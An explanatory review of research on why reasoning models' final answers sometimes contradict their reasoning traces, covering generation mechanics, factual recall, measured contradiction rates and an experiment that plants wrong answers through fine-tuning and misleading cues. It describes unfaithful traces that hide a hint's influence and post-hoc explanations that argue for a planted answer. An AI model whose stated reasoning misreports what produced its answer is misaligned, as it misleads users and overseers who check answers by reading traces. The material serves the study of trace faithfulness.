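# Why the final answers of reasoning models sometimes contradict their own reasoning traces

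## How a reasoning model gets from question to answer

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it gives an answer. Examples include OpenAI's o-series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The written working is the reasoning trace (papers also call it chain of thought, thinking or draft), and the final answer is the reply the user receives after the trace ends. Given a multiple-choice physics question, such a model might write several hundred words of algebra, settle on option B, end the trace, and then write a short reply that gives B as the answer.

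Occasionally, the trace concludes that the answer is B, but the final answer is C. This mismatch is a contradiction, and it matters to anyone who reads traces to check answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that visible working can help users judge how far to trust a model, but following a sound argument for B does little to help a reader judge an answer of C. In a person's exam script, the mismatch would look like a slip of the pen. A language model can produce it in more ways, which follow from how the model generates text.

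### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

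P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A reasoning model works in the same way, except that special marker tokens fence off the first part of its output as the trace. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the final answer. Grouping the steps then gives the form that appears in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025):

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

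The model samples a trace z given the question x, then samples an answer y from p(y | x, z), so the answer depends on the question as well as the trace. If the trace concludes B, the answer will reliably match it only if p(y = B | x, z) is close to 1. Training may raise this probability, but nothing in the formula requires it to be that high, so a model can give B a probability of 0.7 after a trace that concludes B.

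The text before the answer can include more than the question and the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) includes the conversation history in the input context along with the task prompt, so a user's remark from three turns earlier ("I'm fairly sure it's C") is as available to the model as the trace is when it generates the answer. The model also uses its weights, the numbers set during training, at every step of the computation.

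Models can answer many questions correctly from the question and their weights alone, without a reasoning trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two ordinary language models on 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% without a trace and 69% with one, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 52% and 77%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models derived from it a ready-made trace containing a single sentence, which said that the thinking was finished. Compared with this, a real trace raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 10% in the smaller models and about 5% in the full one. The comparison probably understates how much reasoning helps, because the prompt still told the models to reason step by step, and they could do so in the reply.

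After the reasoning trace, a reasoning model's reply often works through the problem again, more tidily, before giving the final answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, treat these visible steps as a separate link between trace and answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on addition problems. When they kept the visible steps and replaced the trace with randomised content, accuracy went from 99.6% to 99.4%. When they kept the trace and randomised the visible steps, accuracy dropped to 27.8%. The trace may well have shaped the original steps, but once those were written, the answer depended on them far more than on the trace.

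*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses four causal diagrams to describe how the instruction, the working and the answer can be related. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the working, and the working alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction produces the working and the answer separately, so the working is closer to an explanation of an answer reached another way, and the two can disagree. In full connection, the answer depends on both the instruction and the working. In isolation, neither has a measurable effect on the answer. Because each token may depend on every token before it, a language model can follow any of these patterns, and the same model can switch between them from task to task. When Bao and colleagues replaced numbers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's working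 with random digits, its accuracy fell from 45.4% to zero on multiplication but only from 78.2% to 76.4% on addition. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model without a separate trace, but the addition result shows that working can precede an answer without producing it.

### What happens inside one step

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it.

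Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, mixes the vectors at those positions accordingly and writes the result into the current token's stream. A feed-forward block (or MLP) works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

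p(token) = e^(logit of that token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so answer C keeps some probability even after a trace that clearly concludes answer B, and the size of that probability matters in practice.

Because every component adds to the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of contributions from individual heads and blocks. Suppose, ignoring everything else, that the heads that copy from the trace add 3 to the logit of B, and another part of the network that carries a stored association adds 2 to the logit of C. Softmax then gives B about 73% and C about 27%. If the stored contribution were 4 instead of 2, the percentages would swap, and the model would favor an answer that contradicts its trace even though the trace hadn't changed. In real networks, later layers build on what earlier layers have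 written, and a given contribution rarely comes from the trace or from memory alone.

Attention weights give a rough idea of where answer tokens get their information. In the three smaller R1 models, Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens placed the most weight on other parts of the answer, substantial weight on the trace, and comparatively little on the question. The low weight may understate the question's influence. As they point out, the questions in their sample were short and far from the answer, and an attention head can pick up decisive information from a few tokens.

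### How a stored fact comes out of the weights

The meaning of "a stored association" is clearest for simple facts, whose recall researchers have traced through the network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The researchers ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right completion less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the normal run, to see how much of the lost probability would return. Replacing activations in one run with those from another is called activation patching. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right completion by 18.6 percentage points on average.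 Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same position, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one feed-forward layer to alter a fact, for example to associate the Space Needle with Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that an experimenter can change a remembered answer without changing the prompt. It is weaker evidence of where the fact was originally stored, because Hase and others later changed facts by editing layers that the tracing had not identified.

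Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the fact travels from the weights to the output. Their example is "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple", and they used GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks load the last token of the subject ("Music") with many attributes of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words readable at that position by about 88%; doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.
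2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token pull the matching attribute out of the enriched subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject in these layers, the probability of the right completion fell by up to 60%.

The third step was visible in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, meaning that the output of some attention layer already had the eventual answer as its top word. This is therefore the usual route, but not the only one. Families of models also differ in which layers recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on a wider range of models and found that the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward blocks did in Qwen models,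 including a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Much of the research on contradictions uses Qwen models, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to where the models in that research store facts.

For explaining contradictions, memory retrieval is best defined as producing an answer from an association stored in the model's weights, without deriving it in the trace. These experiments concern one-word completions of short sentences, such as "Seattle", so applying the idea to long exam questions requires an extra assumption. That assumption is reasonable because a reasoning model uses the same weights when it writes its answer and still has access to the question, so it could retrieve a familiar answer.

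### How models learn to write traces

Distillation trains a model to imitate the traces and answers of a stronger one. Developers collect the stronger model's responses and adjust the weaker model's weights to raise the probability of each token in those responses. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes the objective for training on given traces as log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z), the logarithm of the factorisation above, which treats both trace and answer as text to reproduce. The R1-Llama and R1-Qwen models, which appear often in this literature, are Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

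In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model writes its own attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with a known correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", replaces the learned reward model of earlier methods with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Wang and colleagues place the Qwen3 and Phi-4 reasoning models among those trained with this kind of reinforcement learning.

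### Why the answer might depart from the trace

The literature offers four main explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model. Wang and colleagues propose that reasoning through the trace and retrieval from memory compete to produce the answer, so a contradiction appears when retrieval determines the answer after the trace has pointed to a different one. Another explanation is early commitment, in which the answer can be read from the model's internal state before the trace states it. The visible steps may then compute a different value, as in an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026). A contradiction could also arise when the trace reaches a correct conclusion but something else in the context, such as a user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer, leads the model to give a different answer. Finally, training that scores only the answer does not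 directly reward consistency between the answer and the trace.

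## What counts as a contradiction, and how often it is found

Papers on reasoning traces often discuss contradictions alongside three other faults, each of which takes different evidence to find. Suppose option B is the correct answer to a physics question.

- In a contradiction, the trace concludes B and the reply gives C. Anyone who can read both can see the mismatch.
- An unfaithful trace can agree with its answer. If the user hints at C, the model may write an argument for C that never mentions the hint, then answer C. The text matches, and only someone who has tested the effect of the hint can tell that the trace misreports what produced the answer.
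- An invalid trace can lead to a right answer. Two algebra mistakes cancel out, and both the trace and the reply give B. Finding this fault means checking the steps.
- An answer may have no support in the trace at all. The trace breaks off, or wavers between B and D, and the reply gives B. There is no conclusion for the answer to contradict.

A response can have more than one of these faults. If a trace concludes B without mentioning a hint, but the hint causes the model to answer C, the answer contradicts the trace and the trace is also unfaithful.

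Contradictions can occur in three of the four combinations of right and wrong:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace concludes the right answer** | Agreement | Contradiction |
| **Trace concludes a wrong answer** | Contradiction | Agreement if both give the same wrong answer, otherwise contradiction |

"Right" here describes only the trace's conclusion, so a trace that reaches B through invalid reasoning goes in the top-left cell with the sound ones. The table leaves out traces that reach no conclusion.

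Accuracy scores can hide contradictions. Suppose a model's traces reach the right conclusion on 80% of questions and its final answers are also right on 80%. The two could agree every time. Or only the trace could be right on 20% of questions and only the answer on another 20%, which would make 40% of the responses contradictory. Researchers have to compare the trace and answer within each response to tell these cases apart.

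### How researchers read a trace's conclusion

The final answer is usually easy to find because the prompt specifies its format. The trace's conclusion is harder to find because a trace can move from B to D and back to B. Wang and colleagues look for an expected pattern by string matching, and use another model, GPT-4o-mini, when they find none. String matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but a rule that picks up "the answer is B" halfway through a trace will record the wrong conclusion if the trace later settles on a different answer.

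In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a judge model instead. They removed the final answer from each response, translated the non-English responses into English, and asked Llama 4 Scout which option the remaining reasoning supported. The judge could also answer "inconclusive". That option could separate unsupported answers from contradictions, but their main measure, the trace inconsistency rate, counts both.

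People don't always agree on what a trace concludes either. Two annotators in the same study chose the same answer for 80% of the traces they read. On 24 traces where the annotators agreed, the judge matched them on 15 (62.5%). That sample is too small to correct the published rates, but it is a good reason not to give much weight to a difference of one or two percentage points. The judge followed the same protocol as the annotators, who saw the question as well as the trace. A judge that knows the right answer might read it into a vague trace, which would hide some unsupported answers and wrongly flag some traces that led to errors.

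The choice of judge can greatly change how many contradictions a study finds. In *CLARITY*, a study of training on exam questions, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared small judges with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Of the responses that DeepSeek-V3 judged inconsistent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters detected 94%, one with 1.5 billion detected 40%, and one with 0.5 billion detected 21%.

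Contradictions can also be checked for without a judge, by having the model answer again from its finished trace. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this re-elicitation in *TrAC*. They close the trace with the end-of-thinking marker, append "The final answer is", and let the same model write up to 16 more tokens, always taking the most probable one. They then check whether the new answer is equivalent to the original. *TrAC* combines the result with measures of the model's confidence to estimate whether the original answer is correct.

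Yu and colleagues explain the method with a made-up error and made-up scores for the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. In the trace, the model divides both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, then adds 2 to get x = 10. But it copies the intermediate value and returns 8. Re-elicitation gives 10, so the answers disagree and TrAC assigns the response a score of 0.08. If the model had returned 10, the score would have been 0.94. Because 8 is already in the trace as a valid intermediate result, the model may give it a high probability, so the model's confidence in its answer can fail to reveal a contradiction.

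In experiments on five mathematics benchmarks and six models, the original and re-elicited answers agreed on 87.6% of correct responses and 24.7% of incorrect ones. The other 75.3% of incorrect responses are not necessarily contradictions, because the same model gives both answers from the same question and trace. This makes re-elicitation closer to asking twice than to an independent reading of the trace. The method can also miss contradictions, since a model that retrieves C from memory after a trace that concludes B may retrieve C again, which would be recorded as agreement.

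Disagreement between the two answers is ambiguous too, because the trace may have stopped before reaching a conclusion, or the appended words may have made the model skip visible steps it needed. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B take the most probable token throughout both the original response and the second answer, the two answers still agreed on only 77.1% of about 295 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They acknowledge that closing the trace with appended words changes the model's behavior. They also found that only about 78% of traces contained the final answer in any equivalent form. In the rest, the model may have worked out the answer in the reply, in which case the trace neither supports nor contradicts it.

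### Measured rates

Ovalle and colleagues provide the broadest measurements, from about 65,000 traces in six languages. The multiple-choice questions covered fact-heavy subjects such as history and government. Of the six model configurations tested, only Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was a reasoning model in the sense used here. The others wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-32B's responses in which the judge found that the reasoning did not support the answer.

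| Language | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.16 | 0.91 | 3.40 |
| Spanish | 2.28 | 1.71 | 8.09 |
| Ukrainian | 2.28 | 2.38 | 9.00 |
| Arabic | 4.04 | 3.15 | 13.25 |
| Hindi | 4.44 | 3.23 | 11.59 |
| Korean | 9.81 | 8.50 | 18.00 |

If the judge is reliable, these figures are upper limits on contradiction, because they also count inconclusive traces, so contradictions made up less than 1% of the thinking model's English responses. Its accuracy was 88.12%, which implies that its reasoning failed to support about 0.6% of its right answers and 3.4% of its wrong ones. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the higher rate among wrong answers may reflect the model's uncertainty, but a judge biased toward the right answer would produce a similar gap.

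They also emphasize the difference between Latin and non-Latin scripts, but for the thinking model, much of that difference comes from Korean. Ukrainian also uses a non-Latin script, yet its figure is much closer to that of Spanish than to that of Korean. Poor translation into English could have raised the Korean figure, although the researchers checked a small sample of translations by hand.

The rates in CLARITY are much higher. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on judicial examination questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 then judged 23% of the correct responses (285 of 1,236) and 42% of the incorrect ones (365 of 878) inconsistent. Overall, 31% of responses were inconsistent (650 of 2,114), compared with roughly 7% before this training. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 3.4% of its responses to the same validation questions and in 0.8% of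 its responses to medical questions.

Lin and colleagues divide inconsistency into three types, and only some of the 650 cases are contradictions in the strict sense:

- In over-exclusion, the reasoning rejects every option and the final answer selects one or more of them anyway. The answer conflicts with what the trace said about that option, but the trace never settled on a different one.
- In over-selection, the reasoning accepts several options and the answer includes only some of them. These exam questions can have more than one correct option, so dropping one changes the answer. The trace may also have been listing possibilities that it never got round to ruling out.
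- In a dissociated answer, the reasoning explicitly concludes that some options are correct and the final answer gives a different, unrelated one. This is a contradiction by any definition.

The paper plots the three types over training but doesn't give a count for each. Over-selection and dissociated answers account for most of the increase. The 31% figure is therefore also an upper limit on clear contradictions, and their actual share of it is unknown.

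In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count repeated symbols in longer and longer sequences until the models lost count, then read a sample of the stored traces. In 434 of the 697 incorrect traces (62%), the visible reasoning gave no way to derive the integer that the model returned. This 62% is not a contradiction rate, because only some of those traces contradicted the answer. In others, the model described a method without doing any arithmetic, broke off early, or endorsed a number it had named before it started counting. Dai and Fan don't count contradictions separately, so the true number could be anywhere from a handful to most of the 434.

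The breakdown of all 697 incorrect traces doesn't show how often contradictions occur, because it has no category for them. In 140 traces, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, and in 55 the integer it had computed was missing from the reply. In another 57, the model named a candidate answer early and every later check confirmed it. These 57 traces illustrate how reasoning can agree with an answer without supporting it.

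Some correct answers also lacked support in the trace. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers for sequences longer than the model could reliably count, and 30 had no actual count in the trace. One model stopped counting at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. The trace and the answer agree, but nothing in the trace explains where 198 came from.

### Why task and format matter

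The reported rates differ partly because they use different denominators. Dai and Fan's 62% is a share of incorrect traces from a task that pushes models until they fail, whereas Ovalle and colleagues' main rates cover all responses to questions that the models mostly got right. In both *Beg to Differ* and CLARITY, wrong answers had less support from their traces than right ones did. A harder test should therefore give a higher overall contradiction rate, even for the same model.

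The number of possible answers also matters, particularly for invalid traces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared two tasks. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each model's solution against a reference solution, and the working and the answer were almost always both right or both wrong. In the other task, models wrote a critique of two responses and picked the better one. Right choices often came with flawed critiques, at rates of 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

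They explain this by the number of possible answers. A model that guesses is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four equally likely ones. A guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost always wrong, so a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning. The explanation is convincing, but the pairwise figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted a critique as flawed when it had too little in common with a human's, and two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons.

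These figures measure invalid reasoning, which need not involve a contradiction, since a flawed critique that favors response A can lead to a verdict for A. The near absence of mismatches on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence about contradictions, although it is relevant to one cell of the table above. On open-ended problems, if a trace concludes a wrong number, a different final answer is unlikely to be right by luck, so contradictions should mostly be wrong answers after right traces, like the 8 in the algebra example. In multiple choice, a final answer that contradicts the trace is more likely to be right by chance, and accuracy scores will then count it as a success.

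Format also affects extraction. A judge can match a letter more easily than a long expression, but when a question allows several correct options, as in CLARITY, the trace and the answer may agree on only some of them.

### Whether answers "often" contradict their traces

Wang and colleagues introduce their study of reasoning and retrieval by stating that the final answers of reasoning models "often contradict their own reasoning traces". They cite works including Turpin and others (2023), Lanham and others (2023), Chen and others (2025) and Arcuschin and others (2025) for this, but their description of those works is mostly about other faults.

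They cite Turpin and Chen for experiments on biased prompts. In one such experiment, every worked example in the prompt has the answer A. The model's answer to a new question shifts toward A, and its trace doesn't mention the influence. Lin and colleagues likewise cite Chen for models' tendency not to mention hints. These studies test whether the trace discloses what affected the answer. If a model follows the hint and writes a plausible argument for A, its trace is unfaithful but agrees with its answer, so a study could find many undisclosed hints and no contradictions.

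Wang and colleagues cite Lanham and Arcuschin for evidence that final answers don't always depend on the traces before them. This is a separate question from whether answers contradict their traces, because an answer can match a trace it doesn't depend on. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo still got additions right after researchers replaced the numbers in its working with random digits. And when experimenters edit a trace, they partly cause any mismatch that follows, so the mismatch is weak evidence of how often models contradict traces they wrote themselves.

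The cited works do support the weaker claim that something other than the trace can determine the answer, which is all the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues needs as a starting point. Whether "often" is accurate depends heavily on the model and its training. It could fit Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on legal questions, where up to 31% of responses were inconsistent, but it doesn't fit Qwen3-32B answering factual questions in English, where the rate was below 1%. Pressure from a user can also produce contradictions.

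### Hidden and summarised traces

Outsiders can make these comparisons only when they can read the trace. Dai and Fan retrieved reasoning text for 117 of the 122 reasoning configurations they examined, and the other five exposed none. Some providers supplied only a paraphrased summary and kept the trace itself hidden.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the full trace when measuring contradictions. If the conclusion is B in the full trace but C in both the summary and the final answer, a reader of the summary will miss the contradiction. An inaccurate summary can also create a mismatch that the full trace didn't have. Because a summary leaves out most of the text, it may omit a late change of conclusion that would explain the answer.

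Yu and colleagues' re-elicitation method requires continuing the model's output from the end of its completed trace and seeing the probabilities of the new tokens, so it doesn't directly apply to services that hide those probabilities. When a model's trace is hidden, only the provider can compare the full trace with the answer. Outsiders can still add a hint to the prompt and see whether the final answer changes. This tests whether the hint influences the answer, but it doesn't show whether the hidden trace contained a different conclusion.

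## The hypothesis that reasoning competes with memory, and its main experiment

Wang and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), propose that a final answer can contradict the trace before it because memory also affects the answer. They hypothesize that the model both reasons through the trace and retrieves from its weights on the same question, and that these two mechanisms compete to produce the answer.

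The conference poster by Wang and colleagues illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about the name for a sequential segment of a computer's memory that holds data such as a string of characters. The options are (A) stack, (B) queue, (C) external storage and (D) buffer. Suppose the model's weights associate the question's wording with "stack", so that retrieval gives A. Suppose also that the trace rules out stacks and queues because they are ways of ordering access, and external storage because it lies outside memory, which leaves D, the correct answer. The model then answers D if reasoning dominates, but if retrieval dominates it answers A and contradicts its trace.

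### What the hypothesis predicts

This hypothesis fits the "full connection" diagram, one of four that Bao and colleagues drew to show possible causal links between instruction, working and answer. In this diagram, the answer depends on both the question and the working. The hypothesis also claims that the question has its effect by triggering a stored answer.

If the trace alone determined the answer, changing what the model remembers while keeping the trace fixed would have no effect. If memory alone determined the answer, editing the trace would have no effect. If both matter, changing either one should alter some answers.

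That last prediction is easy to satisfy, since a model that completely ignored either its weights or the text in its context would be surprising. Cases where the trace and memory point to two different wrong answers are a harder test. Each should determine the final answer on some questions, but less often than it does without competition from the other.

### How the experiment works

Wang and colleagues begin with an ordinary run, in which the model receives a question x, writes a trace z and gives an answer y. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, so that a later wrong answer doesn't simply reflect an inability to answer the question. Each model therefore has its own set of questions, and a stronger model's set will include harder ones.

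Next, they add a misleading cue to the end of the trace, a sentence that points to a wrong answer y_r. If the original answer was A, the cue might be that a reliable expert suggests B. They then put the question, the original trace and the cue back into the model's context and let it answer again. The context still contains the reasoning that led to the right answer, and only the last sentence contradicts it.

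To interfere with memory, they plant a wrong answer y_t by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Each example pairs a question with its planted answer, and training looks for weights θ′ that make this answer likely:

θ′ = the θ that minimises ℓ(y_t, M(x; θ))

Here M(x; θ) is the model's output for question x with weights θ, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the target a high probability. For multiple-choice questions, the planted answer is the option that the original model scored highest apart from its own answer. This should be the easiest wrong answer to plant, so a randomly chosen option would probably have had less effect.

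Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They trained for eight epochs (passes through the examples) in batches of two, a size they kept small to strengthen memorisation. When it answered without a reasoning trace, the fine-tuned model gave the planted answer to about nine questions in ten.

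Finally, they combine the two changes. In one version, the cue points to the planted answer. In the other, it points to a different wrong answer. In the poster's example, the cue could point to external storage after fine-tuning had planted "stack".

| Run | Weights | Text before the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Question and the model's own trace z |
| Cue only | Original | Question, trace z, cue |
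| Planted answer only | Fine-tuned | Question and a new trace z′ |
| Both | Fine-tuned | Question, original trace z, cue |

In the run with only a planted answer, the fine-tuned model writes a new trace, so the planted answer can affect both the trace and the reply. In the combined run, the model instead receives the trace it wrote before fine-tuning, followed by the cue.

### What the two scores measure

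Two success rates summarise the results. The reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) is the share of questions on which the new answer y′ is the cued one. The retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) is the share on which it is the planted one:

R-PSR = E[1(y′ = y_r)]

T-PSR = E[1(y′ = y_t)]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the questions. An R-PSR of 0.25 means the model gave the cued answer on a quarter of the questions.

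The two scores don't share a natural scale. If a model has an R-PSR of 0.5 and a T-PSR of 0.3, its traces don't necessarily matter more than its memory, because a more forceful cue or a few more epochs of training could change either number. Comparing the same score across subjects or models is safer, as long as the cue and the training recipe stay the same.

R-PSR also measures something narrower than the influence of reasoning, because the cue is an assertion at the end of the trace and contains no argument. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept the correct steps for grade-school mathematics problems and changed only the closing sentence to state a wrong answer. Mistral-7B then gave that wrong answer 98% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. A high R-PSR may therefore reflect the weight a model gives to the last statement in the trace.

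T-PSR does not measure how often a model's answer contradicts its trace. In one example from Wang and colleagues, R1-Qwen-7B originally places the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the mitochondrial matrix, which is correct. After fine-tuning plants the answer "intermembrane space", the model argues for it in its trace and gives it as its final answer, so the planted answer succeeds even though the trace and the answer agree.

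Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation, meaning that the trace argues for an answer the model already had from another source. They measure how often it happens with the post-hoc explanation rate (PER):

PER = E[1(A(z′) = y′ and y′ = y_t)]

A(z′) is the answer they extract from the new trace. Subtracting PER from T-PSR leaves the planted answers that the trace did not support. Some of these contradict the trace, and others follow traces that reached no conclusion.

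### Results on multiple-choice questions

The experiment covers eleven open-weight models. Five are distilled from DeepSeek-R1: R1-Llama-8B and four sizes of R1-Qwen, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The other six are in the reinforcement-learning group: four sizes of Qwen3, over the same range, and two Phi-4 reasoning models. How the two kinds of training affect the scores is a separate question from whether both mechanisms exist.

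Most of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues sort them into eight fields of about 2,000 questions each: mathematics and logic, science and engineering, computing, life sciences, health, business and economics, society, and humanities. They add the easy and challenging parts of ARC, which contains school science questions, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level ones.

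Both perturbations changed some answers in every model and every set of questions. The non-zero R-PSR shows that models do not ignore their traces entirely. The non-zero T-PSR is less informative because the fine-tuned model writes a new trace. Planting could therefore succeed by changing the trace's conclusion, even if the trace alone determined the answer.

Mathematics and logic had lower averages than the other subjects on both scores. Wang and colleagues say T-PSR is low because models compute the answer in the trace instead of remembering it. They say R-PSR is low because the steps of mathematical reasoning can be checked, so a misleading remark has less effect on the conclusion.

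On this reading, a low R-PSR is a sign of strong reasoning, despite the score's name, because a model that relies firmly on its own derivation should disregard an expert's unsupported opinion. But models may just be more certain of the mathematics questions they get right, in which case any push toward a wrong answer would have less effect. This simpler explanation would also account for both scores, so they can't show whether the cause is greater certainty or greater reliance on reasoning.

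The mathematics and logic field includes logical fallacies as well as algebra and statistics. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists logical fallacies among the MMLU subjects with many questions that a model can answer by recalling a stored definition. If such questions are easier to corrupt through memory, they raise the field's average T-PSR, and the figure for calculation alone would be even lower.

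Models can score lower in mathematics and still be misled on most questions. Wang and colleagues report exact mathematics scores for two of the distilled models when the cue and the planted answer conflict. R1-Llama-8B gave the cued answer on 37.8% of questions and the planted answer on 38.1%. R1-Qwen-7B gave the cued answer on 76.2% and the planted answer on 5.9%. Together, these two wrong answers made up 76% of R1-Llama-8B's answers and 82% of R1-Qwen-7B's.

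Larger models also had lower T-PSR, R-PSR and PER, and fewer of their answers changed to a wrong target when Wang and colleagues combined the perturbations. They conclude that larger models rely more on reasoning and are less likely to depart from their original traces. The selection of questions, if anything, biases the comparison against this result, because more hard questions remain in the larger models' test sets, and models might be expected to change their answers more often on those.

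The fine-tuning might also explain the fall in T-PSR. Wang and colleagues describe one fine-tuning recipe for all sizes and don't report how well it planted the answers in each model. If the recipe plants an answer less firmly in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, T-PSR would fall even if the larger model relied on memory just as much. This wouldn't explain the fall in R-PSR, which involves no fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also couldn't test very large models because of computing costs, so it is unknown whether the trend continues beyond 32 billion parameters.

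### The test on free-form questions

In multiple-choice questions, both wrong targets are among the options, and the model only has to pick a letter. To test whether the effects depend on this, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 questions from GeneralThought, a dataset of questions without options. The answers are short and fairly easy to check, such as numbers, nouns and brief phrases. GPT-5-mini generated the wrong answers used for the cues and for planting.

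| Model | Planted answer alone (T-PSR) | Cue alone (R-PSR) | Both, same target | Both, different targets: cued | Both, different targets: planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

R1-Llama-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The planted answer alone succeeded on 32.0% of questions and the cue alone on 56.3%. When both pointed to the same answer, the model gave it 65.2% of the time. (Wang and colleagues label this column as the sum of T-PSR and R-PSR, but it is a single share of answers. Adding the two separate scores would give 88.3%.)

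When the targets differed, R1-Llama-8B gave the cued answer on 45.8% of questions and the planted answer on 18.1%. Each rate was lower than when that target was used alone, as one would expect if the two were competing. The remaining 36.1% of answers matched neither target. Most were presumably the original answers, although the table doesn't separate those from new mistakes.

The other three models fit less well, because adding a rival shouldn't help either side in a simple two-sided contest. In R1-Qwen-7B, adding a conflicting cue nearly doubled the planted answer's success rate, from 29.2% to 55.2%. In Phi4-mini the planted answer's rate also roughly doubled, from 9.5% to 18.5%, while the cue's rate barely changed. In Qwen3-8B the planted answer's rate fell in the conflict, but the cue's rose from 17.9% to 27.7%. With 400 questions, these increases are too large to be sampling error.

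A fine-tuned model that writes its own trace may reason its way back to the right answer. It can't do this in the combined run, which could be why planted answers did better there in R1-Qwen-7B and Phi4-mini. Fine-tuning on a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the right one, which leaves more probability for other wrong answers, including the cued one. This could explain the Qwen3-8B result. On this view, the original answer still competes with the planted and cued ones.

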